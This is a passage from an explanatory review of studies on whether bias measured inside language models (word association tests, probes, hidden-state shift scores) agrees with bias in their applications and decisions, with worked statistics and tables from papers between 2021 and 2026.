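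But in this artificial task Garg could calculate the best score that any method could reach from the full input (the ceiling) and the best score possible without the evidence that the model had to interpret (the floor). The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor had risen only from 0.01 to 0.09. The relevant figure is how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

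It was 0.78 before the switch and 0.82 after. The activations held as much of the available information as before, but less was available. Nobody can calculate the ceiling exactly for ordinary text, and Garg sets it to 1 for most of the published language model probes. In the auditor's case, if even the fresh probe had scored 60% on applications, having people guess the applicants' gender from the same texts would at least show whether the texts revealed it.

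## What did the first studies of bias in embeddings and in applications find?

Researchers first compared intrinsic and extrinsic bias systematically in 2021 and 2022, using word embeddings and small transformers such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The largest model had 2.7 billion parameters, and none was a chat model. These studies still matter because they first made the claim that the two kinds of bias don't correlate, and because one of them kept the readout the same while changing the dataset, which comes close to the experiment needed to separate the two explanations.

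### The word tests

Most of these studies measured intrinsic bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) or a descendant of it. WEAT needs two target lists $X$ and $Y$ of equal length, such as technical and caring occupations, and two attribute lists $A$ and $B$, such as male and female words. Each target word $w$ gets a score for how much closer it lies to $A$ than to $B$:

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(\vec{w},\vec{a}) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

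The effect size is the difference between the average scores of the two target lists, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

In the auditor's invented example, "engineer" scored +0.12 and "nurse" −0.17. If "programmer" scores +0.08 and "teacher" −0.07, the two averages are 0.10 and −0.12, and the standard deviation is about 0.116. The effect size is then 0.22/0.116, or about 1.9 out of a maximum of 2. If all four scores were half as large, the effect size would still be 1.9. It is an awkward measure for ranking models because it depends on how cleanly the two lists separate, not on how far apart they are.

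To test for significance, researchers randomly split the target words into two equal halves many times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. An early draft of the paper that introduced WEAT, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), reports an effect size of 1.50 for the association of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. The corresponding test on people had given 1.35, but the draft warns against comparing the two numbers directly, since the human figure describes variation between people and the embedding figure describes variation between words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

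A bias test on fixed word vectors needs only lists of words, but a test on a transformer also needs sentences to put them in. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), from *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), inserts each word into bland templates such as "This is a[n] …" and compares the resulting sentence vectors. A test that pairs mathematics and art with men and women should give much the same answer as one that pairs science and art with them, and for word embeddings it roughly did. But for OpenAI's first GPT model, the mathematics test had a p-value of 0.89, while the science test had a very different one. One explanation the paper offers is that the templates are less neutral than they look. It also warns that SEAT can detect bias but can't show that a model has none.

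The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) uses natural text instead of templates. Researchers collect many occurrences of each word from a corpus, repeatedly compute the WEAT effect size with different occurrences, and average the results, giving less weight to the noisier ones. In the standard version, each word's vectors come from 10,000 random Reddit sentences.

Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) surveyed these tests in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* and found that scores depend heavily on the templates, the word lists and the choice of vector. Scores from different templates correlated little with each other, according to Orgad and Belinkov's summary. A transformer produces several vectors that a test could use. SEAT uses the one BERT computes for the whole sentence, one variant uses the target word's vector, and another averages vectors from the first four layers.

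*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) later compared the target-word and four-layer variants on 13 models, using the same sixty occupations. BERT's basic uncased version had the highest score on the four-layer variant (1.01) and the second lowest on the target-word variant (0.33). Across the 13 models, the two sets of scores correlate at about −0.13. So two intrinsic measures that share a name, a formula and a word list could rank models in unrelated ways, even before anyone measured bias in an application. The variants also used different templates, so the disagreement has more than one possible source.

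### Embeddings with more bias and with less

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested an assumption behind much of this work, that a lower WEAT score means a fairer application. They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT, and knew of none that had confirmed the assumption.

The researchers needed embeddings with many different levels of bias, so they used two methods to reduce or increase it. The first was to remove up to 5% of the training data. Removing some sentences that fit a stereotype reduces bias ("debiasing"), and removing some that contradict it increases bias ("overbiasing"). The second was to alter finished embeddings with an algorithm called Attract-Repel, which moved "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse. After each change, they recomputed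 WEAT, trained an application on the altered embeddings, and measured the application's bias. They repeated this for two embedding algorithms, word2vec and fastText, producing hundreds of trained models.

One application was coreference resolution, working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested it on WinoBias, comparing stereotypical with anti-stereotypical sentences. The others were detectors of hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For these, the researchers compared precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful tweets that the detector flags) between tweets aimed at different groups.

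No correlation between WEAT and the application gap held across tasks and languages. For coreference, the two had a moderate positive correlation on both precision and recall with word2vec, but none with fastText. For English hate speech, the pooled results also showed no correlation, but the pooled recall results combined two opposite trends: a moderate positive correlation among embeddings altered by Attract-Repel and a moderate negative one among those altered by changing their training text. In Spanish, the two measures of gender bias had no positive correlation under any condition. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that nobody should use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

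Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used embeddings trained on Wikipedia text for coreference and on tweets for hate speech detection, so each application ran on embeddings trained on suitable material. But the two measurements still used different inputs. WEAT used the vectors of a few dozen listed words, while the application used the vectors of every word in Winobias or in thousands of tweets. For bias against migrants, the WEAT lists consisted mainly of personal names, which the researchers note are rare on Twitter because people use @-mentions instead. Since the test tweets seldom contained the listed names, the vectors for those names could hardly have much effect on how a detector treated migrants.

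The results partly support the input explanation. WinoBias and the WEAT lists both rely on common career words, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call this pair as directly matched as possible. They replaced the personal names in one WEAT test with general gender words because names don't occur in the coreference task. This pair gave the clearest correlation. But fastText showed no correlation despite the same overlap in vocabulary, so shared words were not enough. The suggested reason is that fastText builds each word's vector partly from fragments that it shares with other words, so a change aimed at one word spreads unpredictably, which changing the test inputs would not fix.

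### Nineteen models and three alignments

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in transformers in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. They scored 19 pretrained models on how unevenly each one treats groups defined by gender, race or religion. A model's score on a measure was the variance across groups, so a model that treats all groups alike would score zero. They then correlated the scores across models.

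Their intrinsic measures were CEAT and two measures based on output probabilities, one of them from StereoSet, a dataset of stereotypical sentences and their counterparts. Their extrinsic measures covered two detectors of toxic language, and the toxicity, sentiment and stereotyping of text that the models generated from BOLD, a set of prompts taken from Wikipedia. When toxicity and sentiment were the extrinsic measures, their correlations with the intrinsic measures ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were significantly positive.

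After getting a null result, Cao and colleagues looked for the cause by aligning the measures in three respects, one at a time.

The first alignment concerned the notion of bias. CEAT compares groups with pleasant and unpleasant words, but most of the extrinsic measures concern toxicity, and a word like "failure" is unpleasant without being toxic. Cao and colleagues picked 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words from a toxicity dataset and recomputed CEAT with them. The correlations changed like this:

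| Extrinsic measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detector | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Hate speech detector | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

Of the nine correlations with toxicity measures, eight rose and one stayed the same, and their average rose from 0.11 to 0.39. The correlations with sentiment fell for gender and race, as one would expect if the new words had made CEAT a better measure of toxicity and a worse measure of sentiment. The correlation of 0.91 is based on only 12 models, because Cao and colleagues left out seven that were unsuitable for generating text. Even so, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.70 to 0.97.

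This is good evidence that a mismatch in what was measured had hidden a relationship. It isn't evidence that differences between the input texts caused the disagreement, and it even counts slightly against that explanation. CEAT still took its vectors from Reddit sentences while the models continued prompts from Wikipedia, yet the two measures agreed closely, at least for gender.

The second alignment was of racial groups. StereoSet and BOLD cover different ones, so Cao and colleagues restricted both to the four they shared, using "Japanese" and "Britain" in StereoSet to represent Asian and White. The correlation between the StereoSet score and "regard", a measure of how respectfully generated text treats a group, rose from −0.08 to 0.19 (p = 0.56). The correlation between the StereoSet score and stereotyping in generated text rose from −0.18 to 0.08 (p = 0.80).

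The third alignment matched the source of the sentences. Crowdworkers wrote StereoSet to elicit stereotypes, while BOLD's prompts come from an encyclopedia, so Cao and colleagues had the models continue context sentences from StereoSet instead. The correlation with stereotyping in the generated text, again for race, went from −0.18 to 0.02 (p = 0.98).

That last figure is only weak evidence that matching the inputs does nothing. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and its standard error is around 0.3, so a true correlation of 0.4 could easily have produced an estimate of 0.02. The inputs also weren't identical, because the models generated text from StereoSet's contexts, while the StereoSet score came from comparing the probabilities of ready-made sentence pairs in another part of the dataset. And since output probabilities count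 as behaviour in this report, the second and third alignments compared one behavioural measure with another, so they don't test whether representations and behaviour agree.

Cao and colleagues also found that the extrinsic scores were unstable. Some of BOLD's religion prompts already contained toxic or stereotyped content, and filtering out the strongly worded ones moved the correlation between CEAT and sentiment from −0.42 to 0.11. In a small experiment, they ran GPT-2 on the same five prompts at two sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. The share of negative text was 4.6% at a temperature of 0.5 and 15.6% at 1.0.

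### A probe on the task's own texts

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, replaced the association test with a probe and ran it on the same texts as the task. The task was to predict a person's occupation from a short biography in the Bias in Bios dataset. They trained RoBERTa on four versions of the data: the original, one with examples repeated until women and men were equally common in every occupation (oversampling), one with examples dropped to reach the same balance (subsampling), and one without names and gendered words (scrubbing). They trained ten models on each version, each from a different random starting point.

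For the probe they reported compression instead of accuracy, since a probe can reach high accuracy by memorising. Imagine sending someone a list of the genders of 1,000 people, half of them women, when the receiver already has the activations for each biography. Without a probe this takes 1,000 bits, one for each person. With a probe, the sender transmits a small first batch in full, and both sides train the same probe on it. The probe then predicts the next batch, and each label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. That is 1 bit for a coin toss, 0.15 bits if the probe gave the right answer 90%, and 3.3 bits if it gave it 10%. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and go on to the next batch. For $n$ labels with $K$ equally likely values,

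$$\text{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{\text{total bits sent}}$$

If the whole list takes 250 bits, compression is 4. A probe that learns to predict gender from a few examples saves bits early, so compression is high when gender is easy, not merely possible, to extract.

One of the bias measures was the sufficiency gap. It takes everybody whom the model labels as, say, a teacher, and compares the actual occupations of the women among them with those of the whole group. Orgad and colleagues computed it twice: for the models as trained, and again after they had frozen each model's internal weights and retrained only its last layer on the original, unbalanced data. The averages were:

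| Training data | Compression | Sufficiency gap as trained | Sufficiency gap after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 9.45 | 9.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 8.32 | 10.91 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 1.22 | 8.37 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 4.93 | 5.24 |

Subsampling initially reduced the gap the most, from 9.45 to 1.22, but it hardly changed compression, and most of the bias returned after the last layer was trained on unbalanced data. Scrubbing helped less at first, but the improvement lasted. Orgad and colleagues describe the effect of subsampling as superficial debiasing, and recommend using compression to detect it.

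The $r^2$ between compression and the sufficiency gap was 0.202 for the models as trained and 0.567 after the retraining. People usually quote the higher figure, but it describes behaviour after retraining on biased data. Before that, compression accounted for about a fifth of the variance in the models' behaviour on the same biographies. The two measurements therefore still disagreed substantially on matched inputs, because the last layer of the subsampled models wasn't using gender information that the layers below it still contained. Orgad and colleagues confirmed this with a RoBERTa whose internal weights they had never fine-tuned. Its compression was 10.12, yet a last layer trained on subsampled data had a sufficiency gap of only 1.48, compared with 12.02 for one trained on the original data. This is the kind of real disagreement that critics of the input explanation have in mind.

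A model can show high compression without having learned anything about gender. A RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.61 on the biographies, compared with 4.12 for the model trained on the original data, presumably because words like "she" and "husband" can be detected in any network's activations. Some clues to gender also remain after scrubbing. A probe identified gender from scrubbed biographies 68.8% of the time, down from 90.7% before scrubbing, and even among nurses a simple word-count classifier found differences in how biographies describe women and men.

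Orgad and colleagues also tested coreference resolution, using Winobias for both the probe and the task. Before any retraining, compression and the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences had an $r^2$ of 0.821. CEAT had a lower $r^2$ on almost every bias measure, with 0.246 on this comparison and 0.034 on the sufficiency gap for biographies after retraining. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the data may explain the difference, because CEAT took its vectors from Reddit while the probe used the task's own texts. They also suggest that CEAT may be a less precise measure of gender, since a name like "Sarah" also carries information about class and culture. Their comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because both the readout and the inputs changed.

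### The same probe on other texts

Orgad and Belinkov then measured compression again in the models trained on biographies, this time on Winobias sentences, and kept the same behavioural scores. For the sufficiency gap, $r^2$ dropped from 0.567 to 0.025.

The other eight bias measures showed the same drop. Their $r^2$ ranged from 0.046 to 0.567 on the biographies, with an average of 0.27, but reached at most 0.030 on Winobias, with an average of 0.01. If Orgad and Belinkov had run only the Winobias version, they would have reported, as other papers have, that intrinsic and extrinsic bias are unrelated. CEAT's failure on the same models also seems less damning, since the successful probe failed equally badly when applied to texts from another dataset.

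That makes it the strongest single result for the input explanation in the early literature. How far does it carry?

The first problem is that the forty models come from only four training recipes, and models from the same recipe resemble each other. The four averages in the table above (compression against the gap after retraining) correlate at 0.87, but four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers correlate that strongly in one direction or the other about one time in eight. The coreference evidence is even weaker. Two of its four recipes added copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped. Those two had compression near 1.5 and performance gaps near 2.4 points, while the other two had compression near 2.0 and gaps near 7. The $r^2$ of 0.821 mostly reflects the difference between these two pairs, and any readout that separated them would have scored well. When Orgad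 and colleagues repeated the biography experiment with another model, DeBERTa, the result fell from 0.567 to 0.250.

The probe's task may also have changed along with the texts. For the biographies, the probe predicts the gender of the person described, using the vector that sums up the whole text. In the set-up that Orgad and colleagues used for Winobias, it predicts whether an occupation is stereotypically male or female, using the vector of the occupation word, with the pronouns masked. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. If the Winobias measurement followed that set-up, part of the drop comes from a difference in what the probe was trained to detect.

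The models were also fine-tuned on biographies, from which they learned both their task and any debiasing. The differences between the four recipes should therefore show up mainly in how the models process biographies, and may hardly be visible on short artificial sentences about a physician and a secretary. Measuring bias on the task's dataset thus also meant measuring it in the domain used for fine-tuning, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. If the forty models barely differed on Winobias, noise alone would also have kept the correlation close to zero, by the attenuation formula.

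Despite these problems, the findings of no correlation remain in doubt. The papers that reported them also took their readouts on texts far from the task, often with different labels and outside the fine-tuning domain, and the Winobias result shows that such a combination can make an informative probe appear uninformative. That result doesn't show how much of the effect was due to the texts alone. Probing for the subject's gender on biographies from another website, and scoring the task on both sets, would have come much closer to an answer.

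### An application measure that disagrees with itself

Orgad and Belinkov ran another experiment that avoids most of these complications because it involves no internal measurement. They trained the biography classifier on the original data, then scored it on the original test set and on two versions of that set balanced by gender within each occupation, one by oversampling and the other by subsampling.

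One of their measures is the correlation between an occupation's precision gap (the classifier's precision for women minus its precision for men) and the percentage of women in that occupation in the training data. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set, −0.80 on the oversampled set and −0.89 on the subsampled set. The first result suggests that the classifier's precision for women, relative to men, is higher in occupations where women are more common, and the other two suggest the reverse.

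Invented figures for nurses show how this happens. Suppose the original test set has 900 female and 100 male nurses, and the classifier recognises 90% of each. It also wrongly labels 90 women and 30 men from other occupations as nurses, because it is more likely to predict "nurse" when the subject is a woman. Its precision is 810/900 = 90% for women and 90/120 = 75% for men, a gap of +15 points. If the set is then balanced by removing 800 of the female nurses and, for simplicity, keeping everybody else, precision falls to 90/180 = 50% for women and stays at 75% for men. The gap is now −25 points, even though neither the classifier nor its label for any individual has changed.

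The corresponding correlation for the true positive rate barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75. The true positive rate is the share of female (or male) nurses whom the classifier labels correctly, so it stays at 90% however many of them the test set contains. Precision depends on the proportions because it compares correct labels with false alarms from other occupations. The sufficiency gap also depends on them, and went from 1.94 to 0.74 with oversampling and to 9.15 with subsampling.

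Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets. That is sensible for comparing models, although an employer whose applicants are 90% women may care more about precision on those applicants. In the experiment, a different mix of the same biographies turned a strong positive correlation into a strong negative one, even though the texts came from one source and the labels and formula stayed fixed. A researcher who compared an intrinsic measure with this one could have reported agreement or disagreement depending on the test set used.

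### Should anyone expect a correlation?

Cabello and colleagues, by contrast, argue that association bias and fairness are independent in principle, so a missing correlation between them doesn't need to be explained by the inputs or by anything else.

They call a model fair if it works equally well for different groups of users. They imagine a population of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners who share a vocabulary of seven words. Each group complains about one of the others: northerners use "eastern" as a negative word, easterners use "western", westerners use "southern", and southerners use "northern". A classifier trained to detect sentiment in their texts learns that all four words are negative, so it has an association bias against every group. If an engineer removes the bias against northerners by making "northern" neutral, the classifier works no better for northerners,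 who never use the word, and worse for southerners, because it no longer recognises some of their complaints.

Debiasing a group's name helps users who belong to that group only if they use the name more than others do, or differently. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption, and they collect evidence that it's often false. For example, Democrats on Twitter mention Trump and the Republican party more than Republicans do, and some of the words most typical of young female users of Chinese social media are the names of male pop stars. Cabello and colleagues accept reclaimed slurs as an exception.

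They also compared the 13 models on bias and fairness. They measured fairness by how often a model's guess for a missing word matched women's guesses and men's guesses. The base version of RoBERTa was among the most biased on a measure that uses output probabilities, but it had the smallest difference between women and men on one of the two fairness scores. They report no correlation overall, but publish only the signs of the coefficients. Calculated from their tables, the correlation between the four-layer version of WEAT and the difference in accuracy between women and men is about 0.19. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.40 to 0.67, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong relationship or none.

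The thought experiment is valid, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It concerns texts written *by* a group, whereas Winobias, Bias in Bios and the hate speech tests concern texts *about* a group. Cabello and colleagues make this distinction, and say that the result of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues looks similar to theirs but is unrelated. If a classifier handles texts about northerners, the word "northern" will appear often in its inputs, and a negative association with that word can do direct harm.

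*The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports an experiment in which changing the gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of language model, also changed the bias in the model's downstream behaviour. The two biases are therefore not always independent, although a causal link in one model doesn't guarantee a correlation across many models.

The example of the imaginary population can also support the input explanation. The association test and the fairness test disagree about northerners because one uses the word "northern" and the other uses texts in which that word never occurs. If northerners began to write about themselves, the bias would start to affect them, even if the classifier and its associations stayed the same. In this example, whether bias and fairness are related depends entirely on which words appear in the texts.

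## Does the gap between bias measures persist in current chat models?

Researchers still report gaps between bias measures in chat models, but usually between different kinds of measures than in the older studies. Outsiders can't see the activations of most leading models, so newer studies mostly compare two measures of behaviour, a short test that draws out an association and a task in which the model decides or writes something. Two studies from 2026 came to nearly opposite results. In one, strong associations had almost no effect on decisions. In the other, bias measured in hidden states on one set of texts agreed with bias measured in outputs on another set in most comparisons.

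### Surnames and scores

Chilean surnames carry information about class, because families with high-status surnames cluster in a few neighbourhoods of Santiago. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, used ten elite, ten common and ten rare surnames to test eight chat models with 1,032 prompts each. The rare surnames served as a check that the models weren't simply reacting to unusual names.

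In the association test, a model received a surname and had to distribute 100 points over possible outcomes, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. The association score is how many more points high-status outcomes received when the surname was elite than when it was common. For the decisions, Abdullah X wrote 192 profiles of imaginary people seeking a university place, a job, a research fellowship or legal aid. Each model scored every profile three times, without a name, with an elite surname and with a common one, and nothing else in the profile changed.

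| Model | Association (points) | Effect on decision score (95% interval) | Same effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | −0.01 (−0.35 to 0.32) | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.05 (−0.38 to 0.53) | +0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | −0.07 (−0.66 to 0.44) | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | −1.37 (−4.06 to 1.12) | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | +0.54 (−0.89 to 1.93) | +0.031 |
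| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.01) | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | −1.27 (−6.90 to 4.44) | −0.034 |

Across the eight models, association and decision effect correlate at 0.201. To put an interval around a correlation, statisticians first convert it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

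Here $z$ is 0.204 and its standard error is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.447, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from −0.67 to 1.08. This converts to an interval of −0.59 to 0.79 for the correlation. The data are compatible with a strong positive relationship, a strong negative one, or none. Abdullah X acknowledges that the estimate is imprecise.

Even the sign of the correlation depends on the units. It is 0.201 in raw score points but about −0.19 with standardised effects. The spread of scores differs greatly between models. The last two columns of the table imply that one standard deviation is about 1.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick and about 37 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

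The models may also not differ at all in their true decision effects, which would leave the association scores with nothing to correlate with. The variance of the eight decision effects is 0.47, while the published intervals imply that sampling error alone would produce a variance of about 1.35, mostly because of GPT-5.4 Nano. By the attenuation formula, a measure with no reliable differences between models will have a correlation near zero with any other measure.

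The near-zero decision effects are much better evidence, because each can be interpreted without comparing models. Before the main data collection, Abdullah X set 0.10 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter, and then tested each model twice, once to rule out an effect above +0.10 and once to rule out one below −0.10. Five models passed both tests, and four of them (Gemini, Claude, Mistral and Qwen) also had associations of more than 36 points. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano failed because their intervals were too wide, and Llama 4 Maverick's effect was close to the limit. So, at least in these tasks, a model can strongly associate a surname with status and still score people with that surname about the same as others.

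The result is narrower than it could have been because total spending reached $7.10, and Abdullah X had planned further checks only if it stayed below $6.75. Those checks would have repeated some runs, tested an English-language version and run DeepSeek through a second provider. Names still had an effect despite the equal treatment of elite and common surnames. Qwen scored named profiles lower than nameless ones, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones.

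### What a matched version would ask

The association prompts gave the model only a person's surname, so any association it had with the name would show in its answers. The decision prompts added four kinds of legitimate evidence and, in the main version, the weight to give each kind. Gemini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the scores those weights produce. A model that follows a formula this closely can hardly favour anyone, whatever it associates with their name.

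So the gap could mean that these models keep associations out of their decisions, or that a surname has little effect once better information is available. Abdullah X also tested a version without the weights and found no significant difference between elite and common surnames after correcting for multiple tests, but those prompts still contained all the evidence.

The text and the question changed together, as Gemini's results show:

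| What the prompt contains | Question about social status | Request for a score |
|---|---|---|
| Surname only | +62.10 | not tested |
| Surname and full profile | not tested | −0.01 |

A matched study would fill the two empty cells. For the lower left, it would give Gemini the complete profile, minus the person's schools, which would give away the answer, and ask for the 100 points. If elite surnames still gained 60 points while the score stayed the same, the two measures would disagree even on the same input. If the 60 points shrank to almost nothing, that would mean Gemini was relying on the profile instead of the surname, and the difference in inputs would explain the gap. For the upper right, the study would ask Gemini to score or choose applicants from their surnames alone. An elite advantage there would mean that the association affects decisions when other evidence is missing.

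Abdullah X ran one comparison that changed only the permitted answers and kept the same surnames and question. Its second association test let models reply that a surname isn't enough to judge by. DeepSeek, Qwen and both GPT models then declined to judge every time, so GPT-5.4 Mini's association fell from 40.8 points to zero. Gemini inferred status from every elite surname and from no others. The correlation between the two versions of the test, calculated from the published tables, is about 0.80 across the eight models, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.96. The input explanation predicts this higher correlation, but the two versions shared a question as well as inputs, which could also explain it.

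Both measures come from the models' answers. Abdullah X uses "latent association" only as a label for the forced test and excludes internal representations from its scope, so it can't show whether any of the eight models represents something that its behaviour doesn't reflect.

### Hidden states that agree with outputs on other texts

Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, compared representations with behaviour. They wanted to find out, with little computation, whether fine-tuning had made a model more biased. Fine-tuning reshapes the whole vector space, so if a model's score on an embedding association test changes afterwards, the change may reflect the new geometry instead of a change in bias.

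Their solution is to describe each sentence by its similarity to a fixed list of other sentences, which they call anchors. They used 1,000 neutral ones, such as "Women use technology in their daily routines." If $e(x)$ is the average of the final-layer vectors for sentence $x$, its relative representation is a list of cosine similarities:

$$r(x) = \bigl[\cos(e(x), e(a_1)),\ \ldots,\ \cos(e(x), e(a_{1000}))\bigr]$$

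Each model encodes the anchors itself, so the first number always means "similarity to anchor 1", however much the underlying vectors have moved. The next step is to check whether sentences about a group lie closer to positive or to negative sentences in this new space:

$$B = \operatorname{mean}_{s}\Bigl[\operatorname{mean}_{n}\lVert r(s)-r(n)\rVert - \operatorname{mean}_{p}\lVert r(s)-r(p)\rVert\Bigr]$$

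Here $s$ runs over 50 neutral sentences about the group ("[group] go to the park"), $p$ over 100 positive sentences and $n$ over 100 negative ones. A positive $B$ means that the group lies closer to the positive sentences. The shift score is the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original:

$$\Delta B = B_{\text{fine-tuned}} - B_{\text{original}}$$

An invented example with two anchors and one sentence of each kind shows the calculation. In the original model, the group sentence is at (0.6, 0.4), the positive sentence at (0.5, 0.5) and the negative sentence at (0.3, 0.4). The group sentence is 0.30 from the negative sentence and 0.14 from the positive one, so $B$ is 0.16. After fine-tuning, the group sentence is at (0.4, 0.4) and the other two have not moved. The distances are now 0.10 to the negative sentence and 0.14 to the positive one, so $B$ is −0.04 and $\Delta B$ is −0.20,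 which means the group has moved towards the negative sentence.

The outputs came from entirely different texts. Jeliński and colleagues measured how often each model gave harmful responses to discriminatory requests from the WildGuardMix dataset, how often it agreed with stereotypes from the DecodingTrust benchmark, and how toxic its continuations of hateful statements from ToxiGen were. They tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each was fine-tuned in two ways, fully and with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. With three benchmarks, three models and two kinds of fine-tuning, there were 18 settings.

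The shift score correlated significantly with the change in output bias in 15 of the 18 settings. All the correlations were negative, as they should be if $\Delta B$ falls when bias rises, and the strongest was −0.84, for fully fine-tuned Llama on DecodingTrust. So internal and behavioural measures don't always disagree when they are taken on different inputs. The formula also mattered a good deal, since an ordinary association test on the same sentences reached only −0.45 in the setting where the shift score reached −0.84.

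### Why a wide spread favours agreement

The models in this study differed much more than the chat models a customer might choose between. Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned each model once on harmless data and once on a half-harmful, half-synthetic mixture, then averaged the weights of the two results in five proportions. Including the two fine-tuned models, that gave seven versions of each model, from safe to harmful.

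In the earlier example with invented variance shares, two readouts on different inputs correlated at only 0.2 because differences between models accounted for 0.2 of a total variance of 1.0. If fine-tuning adds 3.0 to the variance between models and changes nothing else, the correlation becomes 3.2/4.0 = 0.8. The inputs affect the scores as much as before, but their effect is now small compared with the differences between models.

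The published results fit this account. Jeliński and colleagues also trained 21 versions of Llama separately, with between 0% and 100% harmful data, instead of averaging weights. The correlation between $\Delta B$ and the DecodingTrust change was −0.87, but nearly all of it came from the step between 0% and 10% harmful data, where the average $\Delta B$ dropped from 0.270 to −0.018 and the DecodingTrust change rose from 0.040 to 0.496. Neither changed much above 10%, and among the versions with at least some harmful data the correlation was only −0.216. The relationship looks stronger with WildGuardMix, where the average harmfulness of those six mixtures correlates with $\Delta B$ at about −0.70, though six points are very few. Jeliński and colleagues conclude that the score detects whether harmful fine-tuning has happened, but not how much harmful data was used or which groups are affected.

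They also calculated a general measure of how far a model's representations had moved from the original, which doesn't distinguish positive from negative. On WildGuardMix with fully fine-tuned Llama, it correlated with output bias at 0.67, about as strongly as the shift score (−0.68). On DecodingTrust, the shift score's correlation was clearly stronger (−0.84 against 0.54). Some of the agreement therefore reflects how much harmful fine-tuning a model has had, which would show up in almost any measurement.

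Refusal is another possible common cause. Fine-tuning on harmful data makes models refuse less, and a model that refuses a discriminatory request gives no biased answer. Jeliński and colleagues say they have not separated $\Delta B$ from a change in refusal rate.

A wide spread doesn't guarantee agreement, however. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also gave their word embeddings a wide range of bias, but found no consistent correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the application. One difference is that they changed the application only indirectly, through the embeddings, while fine-tuning on harmful examples changes a model's behaviour directly.

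### An association and a decision in one prompt

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that associations do predict decisions, which seems to contradict the surname study. Their starting point was that GPT-4 does well on ordinary bias benchmarks. On BBQ, for instance, which asks questions about people from different groups, it correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the questions that the text leaves unanswered.

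They then gave eight chat models a word association test adapted from psychology. The model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype plus the share of Ben's words that fit it, minus 1. If six of Julia's seven words are about weddings and six of Ben's seven about the office, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.71. Perfectly stereotyped answers score 1 and balanced ones score 0. The models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

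The results do differ from those on BBQ, but the inputs are also very different. In a BBQ question, a prejudiced answer is easy to recognise as prejudiced, and the model can instead answer that there isn't enough information. Neither is true of the word lists in the association test. Models refused about 20% of the decision tasks but never refused the association test.

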